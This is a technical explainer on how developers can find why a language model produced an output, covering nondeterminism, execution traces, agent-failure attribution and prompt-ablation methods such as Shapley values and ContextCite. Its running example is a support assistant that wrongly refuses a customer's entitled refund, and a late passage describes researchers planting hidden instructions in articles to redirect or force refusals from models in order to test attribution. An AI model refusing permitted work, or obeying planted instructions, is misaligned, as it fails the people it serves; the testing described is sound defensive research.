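# Explaining why a language model produced a given output: what the tools can tell a developer debugging a prompt

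## What a developer asks when asking why

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers build applications on it by writing a prompt, which is all the text the application sends to the model for one answer, including standing instructions, examples, documents from a database and whatever the user typed. The text the model returns is called the completion. When a completion is wrong or unwelcome, the developer wants to know what caused it and what to change. Ordinary debugging is of limited help because no line of code specifies the output. Researchers and toolmakers offer several substitutes, including records of the application's run, experiments on the prompt, scores for single words, studies of the model's internals, and the model's own explanations. Developers can use these to answer different questions, but can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer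 to another.

### How a model makes a completion

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. From that sequence the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop stops at a token that marks the end, or at a length limit. The probability of a whole completion is therefore a product, with each token's probability depending on everything before it:

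P(completion | prompt) = p(t₁ | prompt) × p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × p(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

Multiplying hundreds of small probabilities is unwieldy, so engineers add their logarithms instead and call the sum the completion's log-probability. In the formula, each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so early tokens strongly influence the rest of the reply. For example, a reply that happens to begin with "Unfortunately" will usually go on to refuse something.

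A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. A teaching page from the University of New Mexico explains that a low temperature makes likely tokens even likelier, while a high one brings the probabilities closer together. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1, they have about 69% and 31% at temperature 0.5, and about 55% and 45% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software skips the draw and always takes the most probable token.

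Setting the temperature to 0 should give the same completion every time, but in practice it does not. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports the results of sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. The runs produced 80 different completions, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

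Rounding can make the same prompt produce different outputs. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, a computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch and splits long sums differently for different batch sizes, so other people's requests can slightly change the scores of possible next tokens. This usually doesn't affect the output, but when two tokens nearly tie, it can change which one ranks first, and every later token then follows from a different text. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point in another.

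Small changes in which token a model picks can have large effects in reasoning models, which write a long text before they answer. Yuan and colleagues ran one such model on a set of competition mathematics problems under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, always taking the most probable token. The standard deviation of its accuracy across these combinations was about nine percentage points. Using 32-bit arithmetic removed the variation.

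Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads on the processor. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this, and its evidence is stronger. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one processor, gives identical bits, and all 1,000 Feynman completions came out the same once the company switched to routines whose results don't depend on batch size. Developers who run their own servers can get this consistency, but inference is slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a deterministic mode in SGLang, a program for serving models. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that the Thinking Machines routines still depend on the processor's architecture, so identical output isn't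 guaranteed across different architectures.

Most developers use a model through a provider's interface and control neither the batch nor the hardware. Anthropic once told them in its documentation that temperature 0 would not make results fully deterministic. Now the setting is disappearing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove both temperature and log-probabilities whenever the model reasons before answering, and developers cannot turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts a temperature and ignores it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an economist's study of models sitting a graduate exam, reports sending that model the same prompt twice at temperature 0 and getting reasoning texts that differed in length by roughly 13%.

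Setting the temperature to 0 still helps where it works. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, uses temperature 0 because it limits variation to near ties between tokens. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports how much two small, older models vary. When the same input was repeated exactly at temperature 0, the share of distinct outputs was about 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b; at temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. Altering the input at temperature 0 raised the shares to 0.57 and 0.27. The baseline matters when debugging a prompt because a completion that changes after an edit may have changed for reasons unrelated to the edit.

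A single completion is one sample from a distribution, so a developer usually needs to explain how often a kind of output occurs. *LLMbench* (2026) describes a workbench that sends one prompt between three and twenty times and reports how much the outputs differ. A developer would do better to count decisions than differences in wording, since a model can phrase the same refusal in many ways. Even twenty runs give only a rough estimate. If none of them contains a refusal, the true refusal rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

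### A refused refund

An online shop for kitchen equipment, for example, has a support assistant built on a language model. A customer writes, "My kettle arrived twelve days ago and the lid won't close. Can I have my money back?" The shop refunds faulty goods within thirty days of delivery, so the answer should be yes. The assistant replies that it cannot help with refunds.

The prompt behind this reply contains the returns policy, the customer's order record and a page of instructions. Either of two instructions could have produced the refusal. Somebody added the payments rule, "Do not discuss payments", after a customer pasted a card number into the chat. The hand-off rule, "Decline requests that need a human agent", dates from a time when only staff could process returns.

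A developer who asks "Why did it refuse?" may be asking any of four questions. The first is which part of the prompt mattered. This is a question about inputs and outputs, such as whether refusals would become rarer without the payments rule. Answering it requires comparing completions under different prompts, or using a score that estimates such a comparison.

Or the developer may be asking which step of the application went wrong. Between the customer's message and the reply, the application looked up an order, searched for the policy and assembled the prompt. If the lookup returned nothing, or the search returned an old policy with a seven-day limit, the error may have come from ordinary code rather than from either rule.

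Researchers who study the inside of models ask what the model computed. For example, some internal quantity that was active while the model processed the words "money back" may have made a refusal more likely. Finding it requires access to the model's parameters, or a provider willing to look. Even with a correct finding, the developer may still not know which sentence to rewrite.

A developer can also ask the assistant for its reason. OpenAI recommends a version of this for GPT-6 Astra, which can stop work early when an instruction file contains unclear or conflicting guidance. The developer adds a standing request that, if a file causes a pause, the model name the file, quote the relevant line and explain how it applies. OpenAI says this can be effective, though it gives no figures on how often the quoted line is the real cause. The explanation is sampled text like the rest of the model's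 output, and nothing guarantees that it matches the computation behind the pause. The developer can still delete the quoted line and test whether the pause goes away.

### What would count as a right answer

Suppose the assistant explains a refusal by saying that the shop cannot refund opened items. Many shops have such a rule, so a busy developer might accept the explanation. But this shop doesn't, the prompt never mentions opened items, and the refusals stop once the developer removes the payments rule. The explanation is plausible, meaning that it convinces readers, but it lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what caused the output.

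An explanation can also be faithful without seeming plausible. Suppose the model refuses when the customer asks to "have my money back" but not when the customer asks to "return the kettle". An explanation that blames the word "money" sounds too trivial to be right, yet it may be faithful, because that word could be what triggers the payments rule. Anyone can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, but judging whether it is faithful requires evidence about the model.

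"Caused" can mean that a factor was necessary or that it was sufficient. A factor is necessary for an output if changing the factor changes the output, and sufficient if keeping only that factor preserves the output. Suppose each of the two rules can produce the refusal without the other. The developer deletes the payments rule, and the assistant still refuses. The developer restores it and deletes the hand-off rule, gets the same result, and wrongly concludes that neither rule matters. Each rule is sufficient but not necessary, so the developer has to rewrite both. Suppose instead that the assistant refuses only when both rules are present, perhaps because one marks the topic as off limits and the other gives declining as the response. Then each rule is necessary but not sufficient, and deleting either one stops the refusal. Because outputs are sampled, necessity and sufficiency are matters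 of degree, and a change to the prompt "changes the output" when it shifts the share of refusals by more than rerunning the same prompt would.

Necessity alone is too broad a test for what explains an output. The customer's message is necessary for the refusal, since without it there would be nothing to refuse, but pointing to the message doesn't help the developer. A developer can narrow the question by naming an alternative to what the assistant did. If the developer asks why the assistant refused the refund rather than granting it, the customer's message largely stops being an explanation, because it could have led to either reply. The explanation is then whatever favors refusing over granting, and the two rules are the obvious candidates. If the developer asks why the assistant refused rather than requesting a photograph of the lid, the likely answer is that no instruction tells it to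 collect evidence, which calls for a different edit to the prompt.

A contrast also gives the developer something to measure. If the provider supplies log-probabilities, the developer can subtract the log-probability of a reply that grants the refund from that of the refusal, and see which changes to the prompt move the difference. Otherwise, the developer can count the two kinds of reply over many runs, which gives similar information more slowly. But the prompt doesn't explain every contrast. The 1,000 Feynman runs shared one prompt, and rounding caused eight of them to say "New York City" while the rest said "Queens". The prompt and the model's training can explain at most why the two phrasings were so close in probability.

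### Causes in the training data

Training-data attribution looks for the causes of an output in the model's training data rather than in the prompt, and scores each training example by its influence on that output. The direct test is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the results. This is impractical for a large model, so many methods estimate the effect from gradients, which measure how the model's error responds to small changes in its parameters. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, tested such methods on selecting training data, finding toxic or biased examples and tracing facts to their sources. No method was best on every task, and simpler techniques sometimes matched or beat them. In the search for toxic examples, a gradient method called LESS scored 0.63 out of 1 on an eight-billion-parameter model, but only 0.37 when the data also included safe replies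 to toxic requests. Wildguard, a ready-made safety classifier, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. Attribution did better at tracing facts once the researchers had removed the overlap in wording that lets a plain text search succeed. Even accurate attribution seldom shows a developer how to edit a prompt. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM ATTRIBUTOR*, describe a fine-tuned model (one given extra training on a chosen set of texts) that gave directed-energy weapons as the cause of the 2023 Hawaii wildfires. To explain why the model gave that answer and not "dry weather", their tool compares the training examples behind each, and the comparison points to a single conspiracy post on X. The fix in their scenario is to delete the post, add reliable articles and fine-tune again. A shop that rents its model from a provider usually cannot do this. If its assistant refuses refunds because of caution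 about money learned in training, the developer still has to find an instruction that overrides the caution, and a ranked list of training documents does not supply the wording.

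## Execution traces: what a record of the run shows

An execution trace is the record an application keeps of one run. Tracing software records each operation the application performs in an entry called a span, with its start time, end time and details. Spans can contain other spans. In the kettle conversation, the span for the whole reply contains spans for the order lookup, the policy search and the call to the model. A developer can read the trace to see the order of the steps and how long each one took.

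### What tracing software records

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains common formats for monitoring software. Its conventions for language models are a useful neutral reference, but the project still marks them as in development, so details may change. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields for a model call and for a document search. Some fields are opt-in, so tracing software omits them unless someone turns them on.

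| Part of the run | What a span can hold | Opt-in? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider, model requested, model that answered | No |
| Settings | Temperature, seed, output limit, stop sequences | No |
| Prompt | Standing instructions, conversation, earlier tool results, tool definitions | Yes |
| Completion | Text and tool calls | Yes |
| Usage | Input tokens, output tokens, reason for stopping | No |
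| Document search | Name of the data source | No |
| Document search | Query, documents found | Yes |
| Errors | Type of error, such as a timeout | No |

A trace records the model requested and the model that responded in separate fields, because the requested name can be an alias. In OpenTelemetry's example, an application requests "gpt-4" and the response comes from "gpt-4-0613". If a provider points the alias at a newer model, the response field changes while the shop's code stays the same, which may explain why refusals began on a Tuesday.

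By default, the trace omits the prompt, which is the part a developer needs most. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal information and advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. Somebody at the shop therefore has to turn on content recording before the refusal happens, or the developer will see that the model read 4,100 tokens but not what they were.

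### Faults that a trace settles

If the shop did turn it on, the developer can read the prompt as the application assembled it, which may differ from the template in the code editor. For example, if the team narrowed the payments rule last week to cover only card numbers, but the recorded prompt still has the old wording, the server is running an old version of the prompt. OpenTelemetry's list of fields for model calls doesn't include a template's version, so the developer must compare the texts or have the application record a version number.

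An empty variable is just as easy to spot. For example, the template has a place for the delivery date, but the recorded prompt has "Delivered on" followed by nothing. The span for the order lookup may then show the cause, such as a timeout.

A developer who suspects that a document was missing from the prompt can check the search span in the trace. If it lists only a shipping guide and a warranty leaflet, the model never received the returns policy. The minimum OpenTelemetry recommends recording for each document is an identifier and a relevance score, so the span may not include the text. If a colleague has since rewritten a document under the same identifier, looking it up will return the new text, and only the recorded prompt will show what the model read.

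Truncation is harder to diagnose because the cut may exist only in the trace. An application may shorten a long prompt to fit a limit, so that the policy breaks off before the clause about thirty days, but OpenTelemetry also lets tracing software shorten the messages it stores. The token count helps to distinguish the two cases. If the stored text comes to about 900 tokens and the provider counted 4,100, the model received much more than the trace contains.

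In all these cases the developer can be sure that the fault occurred, but less sure that it caused the refusal, since the payments rule might produce a refusal even with the delivery date in place. To find out, the developer has to repair the fault, which they will want to do anyway, and run the conversation again several times.

A refusal is harder to explain when the trace has nothing wrong in it. The policy is there, the date is correct, and both rules appear as written, but the model still refused. The application could record only the text it sent to the provider and the text it got back, so the trace doesn't show how one led to the other.

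### What providers leave out of the record

Log-probabilities and the reasoning trace that many models write before they answer would also narrow the gap. A developer who runs an open-weight model can record both, but customers of the large providers get much less of this data.

Among OpenAI's GPT-6 models, only GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna let developers turn reasoning off, which they must do to get log-probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets code written for OpenAI's interface call Claude models. The layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves their field empty. It also ignores the seed, a number that makes repeated outputs more likely to match on services that support it. The evidence for Google is thinner. An undated reply to Jiri_Podivin in the Google developer forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*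 says that Gemini does not yet return log-probabilities through its OpenAI-compatible route. The reply doesn't cover Google's native interface, so a developer would have to check that for the model in question.

Without log-probabilities, the developer has to count replies, which takes many runs when the effect is small. If an edit lowers the refusal rate from 50% to 40%, the developer needs nearly 400 runs of each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. With log-probabilities and no reasoning step, one run of each prompt could reveal a shift in probability at the token where refusals and compliant replies diverge.

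All three companies withhold the reasoning trace itself from developers. OpenAI returns a count of reasoning tokens and, on request, a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that a second model writes the summary, and that the newest models provide one only on request. Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models give the first few lines of reasoning in more detail, which Anthropic considers particularly helpful for work on prompts. According to Google's *Gemini の思考*, the Japanese edition of its guide to reasoning models, each reasoning step comes with an encrypted record of the model's internal state and an optional summary, which may be empty, for example when the model did little reasoning.

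Telling the model to write out its reasoning in the reply may not get around this. Anthropic warns that several of its models, including Claude Fable 5.2, may refuse such a request, and that the response then carries the label "reasoning_extraction". The shop's developer could therefore cause a second, unrelated refusal while investigating the first.

These restrictions rule out some simple checks. With full reasoning traces, a developer could search a thousand of them for a line such as "the payments rule applies here" and compare how often it appeared in refusals and in refunds. A summary may omit or reword the line, so not finding it there proves little. Even in the full text, the line would only suggest a cause, because a model's written reasoning may not match what caused its answer.

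The token counts still help explain why a customer received an empty message. Hidden reasoning counts toward the same output limit as the visible reply, and OpenAI notes that a model can reach that limit before it writes any visible text. The trace then shows the response's status as "incomplete" and the token limit as the reason. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when a developer starts experimenting.

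### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

So far the run has contained a single model call, but an agent is a model that works in a loop, choosing a tool, reading the result and choosing again until it treats the task as finished. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes runs of dozens or even hundreds of steps. An ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point of failure, but an agent can make a mistake early, carry on and deliver a wrong result at the end. The developer then has to find the mistake in the trace.

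Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can do this search. They built a dataset called Who&When from the failure logs of 127 systems in which several agents share a task. Each log is labelled with the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive error. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) lists the three ways they used a model as a judge: all-at-once (reading the whole log before answering), step-by-step (going through the log one step at a time) and binary search (repeatedly picking the half that contains the error).

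The best results were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. The gap is partly because a log has far more steps than agents, so a guess at the step is less likely to be right. But some methods did worse than random choice, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that even the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 were not good enough for practical use. Knowing the agent helps a developer a little by reducing the number of prompts to inspect, but an agent may act many times in a run.

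*TRAIL* (2025) introduced a differently designed benchmark, which *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes and uses to test a newer method. The benchmark has 148 traces in OpenTelemetry's format, some from a team of agents answering research questions and some from a single agent fixing software. Annotators marked 841 errors in them, between five and six per trace, and recorded each error's location, category, supporting evidence and level of impact. A judge that finds an error in a failed run may therefore not have found the one that made it fail. In the refund case, an agent might misspell the customer's name, search twice for the same order and apply an expired policy, and only the last error would matter to the customer.

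Later researchers have tried to shorten what the judge reads or put it in a better order. One tool, AgentRx, has a model write conditions that a correct run should meet, such as looking up an order before deciding on a refund. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* says the tool checks every step against these conditions and passes the results to the judge. *FALAT* (2026) follows the dependencies between steps to choose the one responsible for the failure, then checks nearby steps in case its choice was plausible but wrong. In tests on Who&When with three different models, it identified both the responsible agent and the step more accurately than two specialized methods and directly prompted models.

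Other groups train a model for the job. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes AgenTracer, an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 2,500 failed runs with labeled steps. A method called OAT trains only on successful runs and looks for departures from them, so it needs no labels, but its training includes no failures.

The 14.2% figure reflects the models and methods of early 2025, so it is a poor guide to what a developer could achieve now. But in October 2026, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* still described model judges as costly and potentially unreliable on long runs.

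### Why annotators disagree

All these accuracy scores measure agreement with labels that are themselves open to dispute. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* describes the labels as often ambiguous, because identifying the decisive step may take substantial knowledge of the subject. Someone who doesn't know the shop's policies could easily mistake an expired seven-day limit for the current one.

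The definition of a "decisive" error also varies between papers. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* uses the earliest critical error that causes the failure, while *FALAT* uses an error whose correction would recover the final outcome. Suppose the refund agent retrieves the expired policy at step 2. At step 5 it opens an order record with the note "30-day returns apply" and ignores it, and at step 8 it refuses the refund. An annotator using the first definition would choose step 2, but one using the second could choose step 2 or step 5, since heeding the note would have been enough to correct the outcome. *RecordRoute* (2026) allows for such cases by accepting multiple responsible agents and multiple locations for the decisive error when the annotation includes them.

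Sometimes no step in a trace is at fault. MAST, a study of more than 1,600 traces from multi-agent systems, found 14 kinds of failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* concludes from it that poor coordination and flawed system design do as much harm as errors by individual models. If the shop never gave its agent a way to check whether a policy is current, one annotator may blame the step that used the old policy, while another may reasonably blame the designer.

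FALAT's definition also includes a prediction that the run would have succeeded if the step had been right. An annotator who only reads the log has to imagine the rest of that corrected run. *DeFA* (2026) has a model do this instead, considering at each suspect step whether a correct alternative was feasible and whether the run would then have succeeded. In one example from Who&When, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent compares two rankings at step 16, and step 19 outputs the resulting count. DeFA attributes the failure to step 16, which matches the benchmark's label, but neither judgment involved rerunning the task with that step corrected.

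### Replaying a run from an edited step

Running the task again is the better test. The developer restores the application to its state just before the suspect step, replaces that step with a correct one, discards everything after it and lets the agent continue. Because outputs vary from run to run, the developer repeats this many times, and also runs the agent onward from the original, uncorrected step. The comparison gives the effect of the step:

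effect = share of successes after the corrected step − share of successes after the original step

If the refund agent grants the refund in 18 of 20 replays after the developer swaps the expired policy for the current one, but in only 3 of 20 with the expired policy, the policy clearly matters. If it instead grants the refund in 17 of 20 replays with the expired policy, it usually recovers from the mistake, and the original failure owed more to unlucky sampling later in the run. A reader of the original trace couldn't distinguish these cases, because the trace contains only the continuation that failed. Replays can also show that correcting either step 2 or step 5 makes the run succeed, in which case two annotators who disagreed about which one caused the failure were both right.

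The correction has to repair the error without supplying the answer. If the developer replaces step 5 with "This customer is entitled to a refund", the agent will probably grant the refund simply because the edit told it to. Replaying the run with live tools could also pay the customer twenty times. Developers can use a test system or feed in the recorded results instead, but the recorded results may not be enough if a replay takes a new path and requests something the original run never looked up.

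Closed interfaces also limit what a developer can change when replaying a run. When developers send back tool results, Anthropic requires them to include the model's reasoning blocks unchanged. If a block's text is hidden, the server ignores anything the developer writes in its place. A developer can therefore replace a tool result and replay from there, but cannot correct the model's reasoning and see what follows.

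OpenAI restricts a different kind of edit. From GPT-6.2 on, if a developer changes something early in a conversation, the interface removes the hidden reasoning that came after the change. This doesn't affect an ordinary replay, which discards the later steps anyway. But if the developer keeps all eight steps of the refund run, changes only the payments rule at the top of the prompt, and asks for the final reply again, the model receives a different rule and also loses its earlier reasoning. Either could change the reply. The interface reports the removal with the reason "prefix_mismatch". It also removes the reasoning when a developer switches to another model family or to a less capable model, which complicates testing whether a different model would have avoided the mistake.

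A replay may also lead the developer to a model call that received the right order, the current policy and the correct date but still produced a refusal. Replacing the refusal with an approval would fix the run, but it would not show what in the prompt caused the refusal. To find that out, the developer has to change the prompt instead of the output.

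## Experiments on the prompt: removing and changing its parts

When the trace shows nothing wrong, a developer can experiment on the prompt by changing one thing, calling the model again and comparing the completions. Several methods turn such comparisons into attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the prompt contributed to a completion. Most require repeated calls but no access to the model's internals, although many also need probabilities that some providers withhold.

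### Removing one part at a time

The simplest method removes one part of the prompt, such as a sentence or a document, and leaves everything else in place. The leave-one-out score is the logarithm of a ratio:

score = log [ P(completion | full prompt) / P(completion | prompt without the part) ]

A score of zero means the part made no difference, and a positive score means it made the completion more likely. Scoring ten parts takes eleven measurements, one for the full prompt and one for each shortened version.

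Suppose the developer at the kitchen shop knows the exact probability that the assistant refuses the kettle refund under four versions of the prompt:

| Payments rule | Hand-off rule | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 0.90 |
| Removed | Present | 0.88 |
| Present | Removed | 0.87 |
| Removed | Removed | 0.10 |

Removing the payments rule lowers the probability of the refusal by 0.02, and removing the hand-off rule lowers it by 0.03. The log ratios also round to 0.02 and 0.03. But removing both rules lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.10. The rules are redundant, since either one is enough to produce the refusal.

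Real prompts contain a lot of redundancy. Its sources include restated instructions, overlapping documents and earlier turns of a conversation (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026, *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*). In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) asked models cybersecurity questions with six passages of context and used attribution methods to pick the most important passages. On the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, keeping only the three passages chosen by the TracLLM method preserved all the accuracy that the context had added. But removing those three lost only 44% of that gain, because the other passages could supply much of the same information.

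The second copy may also be in the model's parameters. If the model already learned a fact in training, deleting the sentence that states it may change nothing. A low score can mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content. Trinh and colleagues trained models on some of the passages and tried to use four attribution methods' scores to separate the passages the models had learned from those they hadn't. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

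A passage can get a low score even if the model used it. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) used classifiers to predict, from a model's internal state, whether an answer came from memory or from the context. When either source would have been enough, the classifiers attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. If those attributions are right, the model often uses a passage it didn't need, and a removal test is likely to miss this.

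### Averaging over combinations

The Shapley value deals with redundancy by testing each part in many combinations. It comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the players are parts of the prompt. Imagine adding them one by one to a prompt that lacks them all, and noting how much each one raises the probability of refusal when it arrives. A part's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

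φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other parts, |S| is the number of parts in the set, N is the total number of parts, and v(S) is the probability of refusal when the prompt contains only the parts in S.

Two rules can be added in only two orders. If the payments rule is added first, it raises the probability by 0.77, from 0.10 to 0.87. If it is added second, it raises the probability by 0.02. Its value is the average, 0.395. The hand-off rule adds 0.78 if it comes first and 0.03 if it comes second, so its value is 0.405. Both rules now have large values, and the values add up to 0.80, the difference in probability between having both rules and having neither.

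That last property is called efficiency. According to *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, the Shapley value is the only attribution that satisfies efficiency and three other conditions. Those conditions are that interchangeable parts get equal values, a part that never changes anything gets zero, and the values for the sum of two measurements are the sums of the separate values.

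These conditions don't guarantee that a developer can tell from the values what to do. Suppose the assistant is likely to refuse only when both rules are present. The probability of refusal is 0.90 with both rules, 0.12 without the payments rule, 0.13 without the hand-off rule and 0.10 without either. The Shapley values are then 0.405 for the payments rule and 0.395 for the hand-off rule, the reverse of the original case. Here the developer can fix the refusal by rewriting either rule, but in the original case both need rewriting. The contributions behind each average are more informative. In the original case, the payments rule contributes 0.02 to the full prompt, so it is barely necessary, and 0.77 to a prompt with neither rule, so it is nearly sufficient.

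The number of measurements also grows quickly. Exact Shapley values require measuring 1,024 subsets for ten parts and more than a million for twenty. Researchers therefore estimate the values from a sample of subsets, and *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) tries to make this more efficient. A developer who is mainly worried about redundancy can instead test the full prompt, every single deletion and every deletion of a pair. For ten parts, which form 45 pairs, this takes 56 versions. It would reveal the two rules but miss three copies of the same instruction.

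### Counting replies or reading probabilities

In practice the developer doesn't know the probabilities and may have to estimate them by counting refusals. The number of runs needed for each version, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, is roughly:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling 0.90 from 0.87 takes about 1,770 runs of each version, and telling 0.90 from 0.88 takes about 3,840, but telling 0.90 from 0.10 takes fewer than ten. A developer who can make only a few runs should therefore begin with a large change, such as removing the whole page of instructions, and restore the pieces afterward. The Shapley values in the example are large, so they also take fairly few runs to estimate. With a hundred runs of each of the four versions, each estimate would be within about 0.06 of the true value, at the 95% confidence level.

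Researchers often use far fewer runs. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) removes each of three components from a prompt and samples five completions per version to find the component whose removal changes the answer most often. In one example, a word problem came with an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. All five original answers were 1. After the researchers removed the quantities from the problem, one of the five new answers was 2. One change in five is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 72%. Five runs can identify a component whose removal nearly always changes the answer, but they can't rank components with similar effects.

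Log-probabilities remove most of this sampling problem, because one call per version can replace hundreds of counted replies. However, each log-probability applies to one exact text, while the developer cares about refusals in general. Deleting the payments rule might make "I can't help with refunds" less likely but "Our team handles refunds" more likely, which would leave the customer no better off. The developer can reduce this problem by scoring several typical refusals and several replies that grant the refund. With a reasoning model, the reply also depends on reasoning that differs from run to run, so a single call gives at best the probability of the reply after one particular piece of reasoning.

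Better measurement doesn't solve redundancy either. With perfect log-probabilities, the leave-one-out scores of the two rules would still be 0.02 and 0.03.

### ContextCite

*CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gets scores from a small number of random combinations. It splits the context into parts, usually sentences, and creates shortened versions in which each part has a 50% chance of staying in. It then gives the model each shortened context with the question and the original answer, and records how probable that answer would have been, without asking the model for a new one.

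The software then converts each probability p to log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, but this scale has no limits, so it suits a linear model better:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Each x is 1 if the version contains that sentence and 0 if it doesn't. The software fits the weights with LASSO, a kind of regression that penalizes large weights and sets many to exactly zero. The remaining weights are the attributions.

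LASSO suits the task because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. The number of calls needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. ContextCite traced the answer to two of them using 32 shortened versions of the context, while leave-one-out would have needed 98.

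Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two question-answering datasets and one news-summary dataset, using up to 1,000 examples from each and two small open-weight models. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of removing random sets of sentences. With 32 calls, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and scores derived from text similarity, attention or gradients. It takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, but the calls can run in parallel and can be reused to explain every sentence of the answer.

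Later tests are less one-sided. Trinh and colleagues point out that the earlier measures favor methods like ContextCite, which fits the same kind of quantity the tests measure. They tested whether the top-ranked passages were necessary and sufficient for a correct answer, and TracLLM did best in seven of nine comparisons.

For a developer investigating a refusal, the most relevant tests are those with planted instructions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in articles to change the model's answer, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time, though some of the test sets had only about 20 examples. In one of the failures, the researchers had planted a string of characters in an article about Tupper Lake, New York, to make the model Phi-3-mini refuse to summarize it. The model refused, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a Vietnam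 War protester who had set himself on fire. The model also refused without the planted string, so ContextCite had found a cause that the researchers hadn't put there.

Random removal helps with redundancy because about a quarter of the versions lack both members of any given pair. If the software fitted the four versions of the refund prompt, ignoring the penalty, the weights would be 2.15 for the payments rule and 2.24 for the hand-off rule, so a developer would notice both. But the fitted model would predict that deleting the payments rule lowers the probability of refusal from 96% to 73%, when it actually falls from 90% to 88%. A linear model adds up separate effects, so it cannot represent two rules that substitute for each other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect such failures when many sentences contain the same information, and they suggest holding out a few shortened versions to check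 the model's predictions. More copies make the problem worse, because if a prompt states the same rule five times, only about one version in 32 will lack every copy.

The method can also miss a cause when the developer asks about only part of a reply. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the first sentence, so removing the source of the birth year from the prompt may barely change the age's probability. For the same reason, a developer should score a refusal that begins with "Unfortunately" from that word onward.

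### What newer methods change

Adding terms for combinations of parts is the most direct answer to redundancy. The four refund probabilities fit this equation exactly, where B is 1 if the payments rule is present and C is 1 if the hand-off rule is present:

P(refusal) = 0.10 + 0.77 B + 0.78 C − 0.75 B C

The large negative term shows that the rules overlap. *SPEX* (2025) describes a method that searches for such terms in long inputs. In a context of 128 sentences, the three-way combination it ranked as most important consisted of sentences that people had labeled as belonging together. SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls for 100 parts, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). The ProxySPEX method needs about a tenth as many, because when a combination matters, the smaller combinations within it usually matter too. It predicted the model's outputs roughly 15% to 25%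 better than a linear model did. Even 2,000 calls is a lot for debugging one refusal, but a developer can reduce the number by dividing the prompt into ten or twenty sensible parts.

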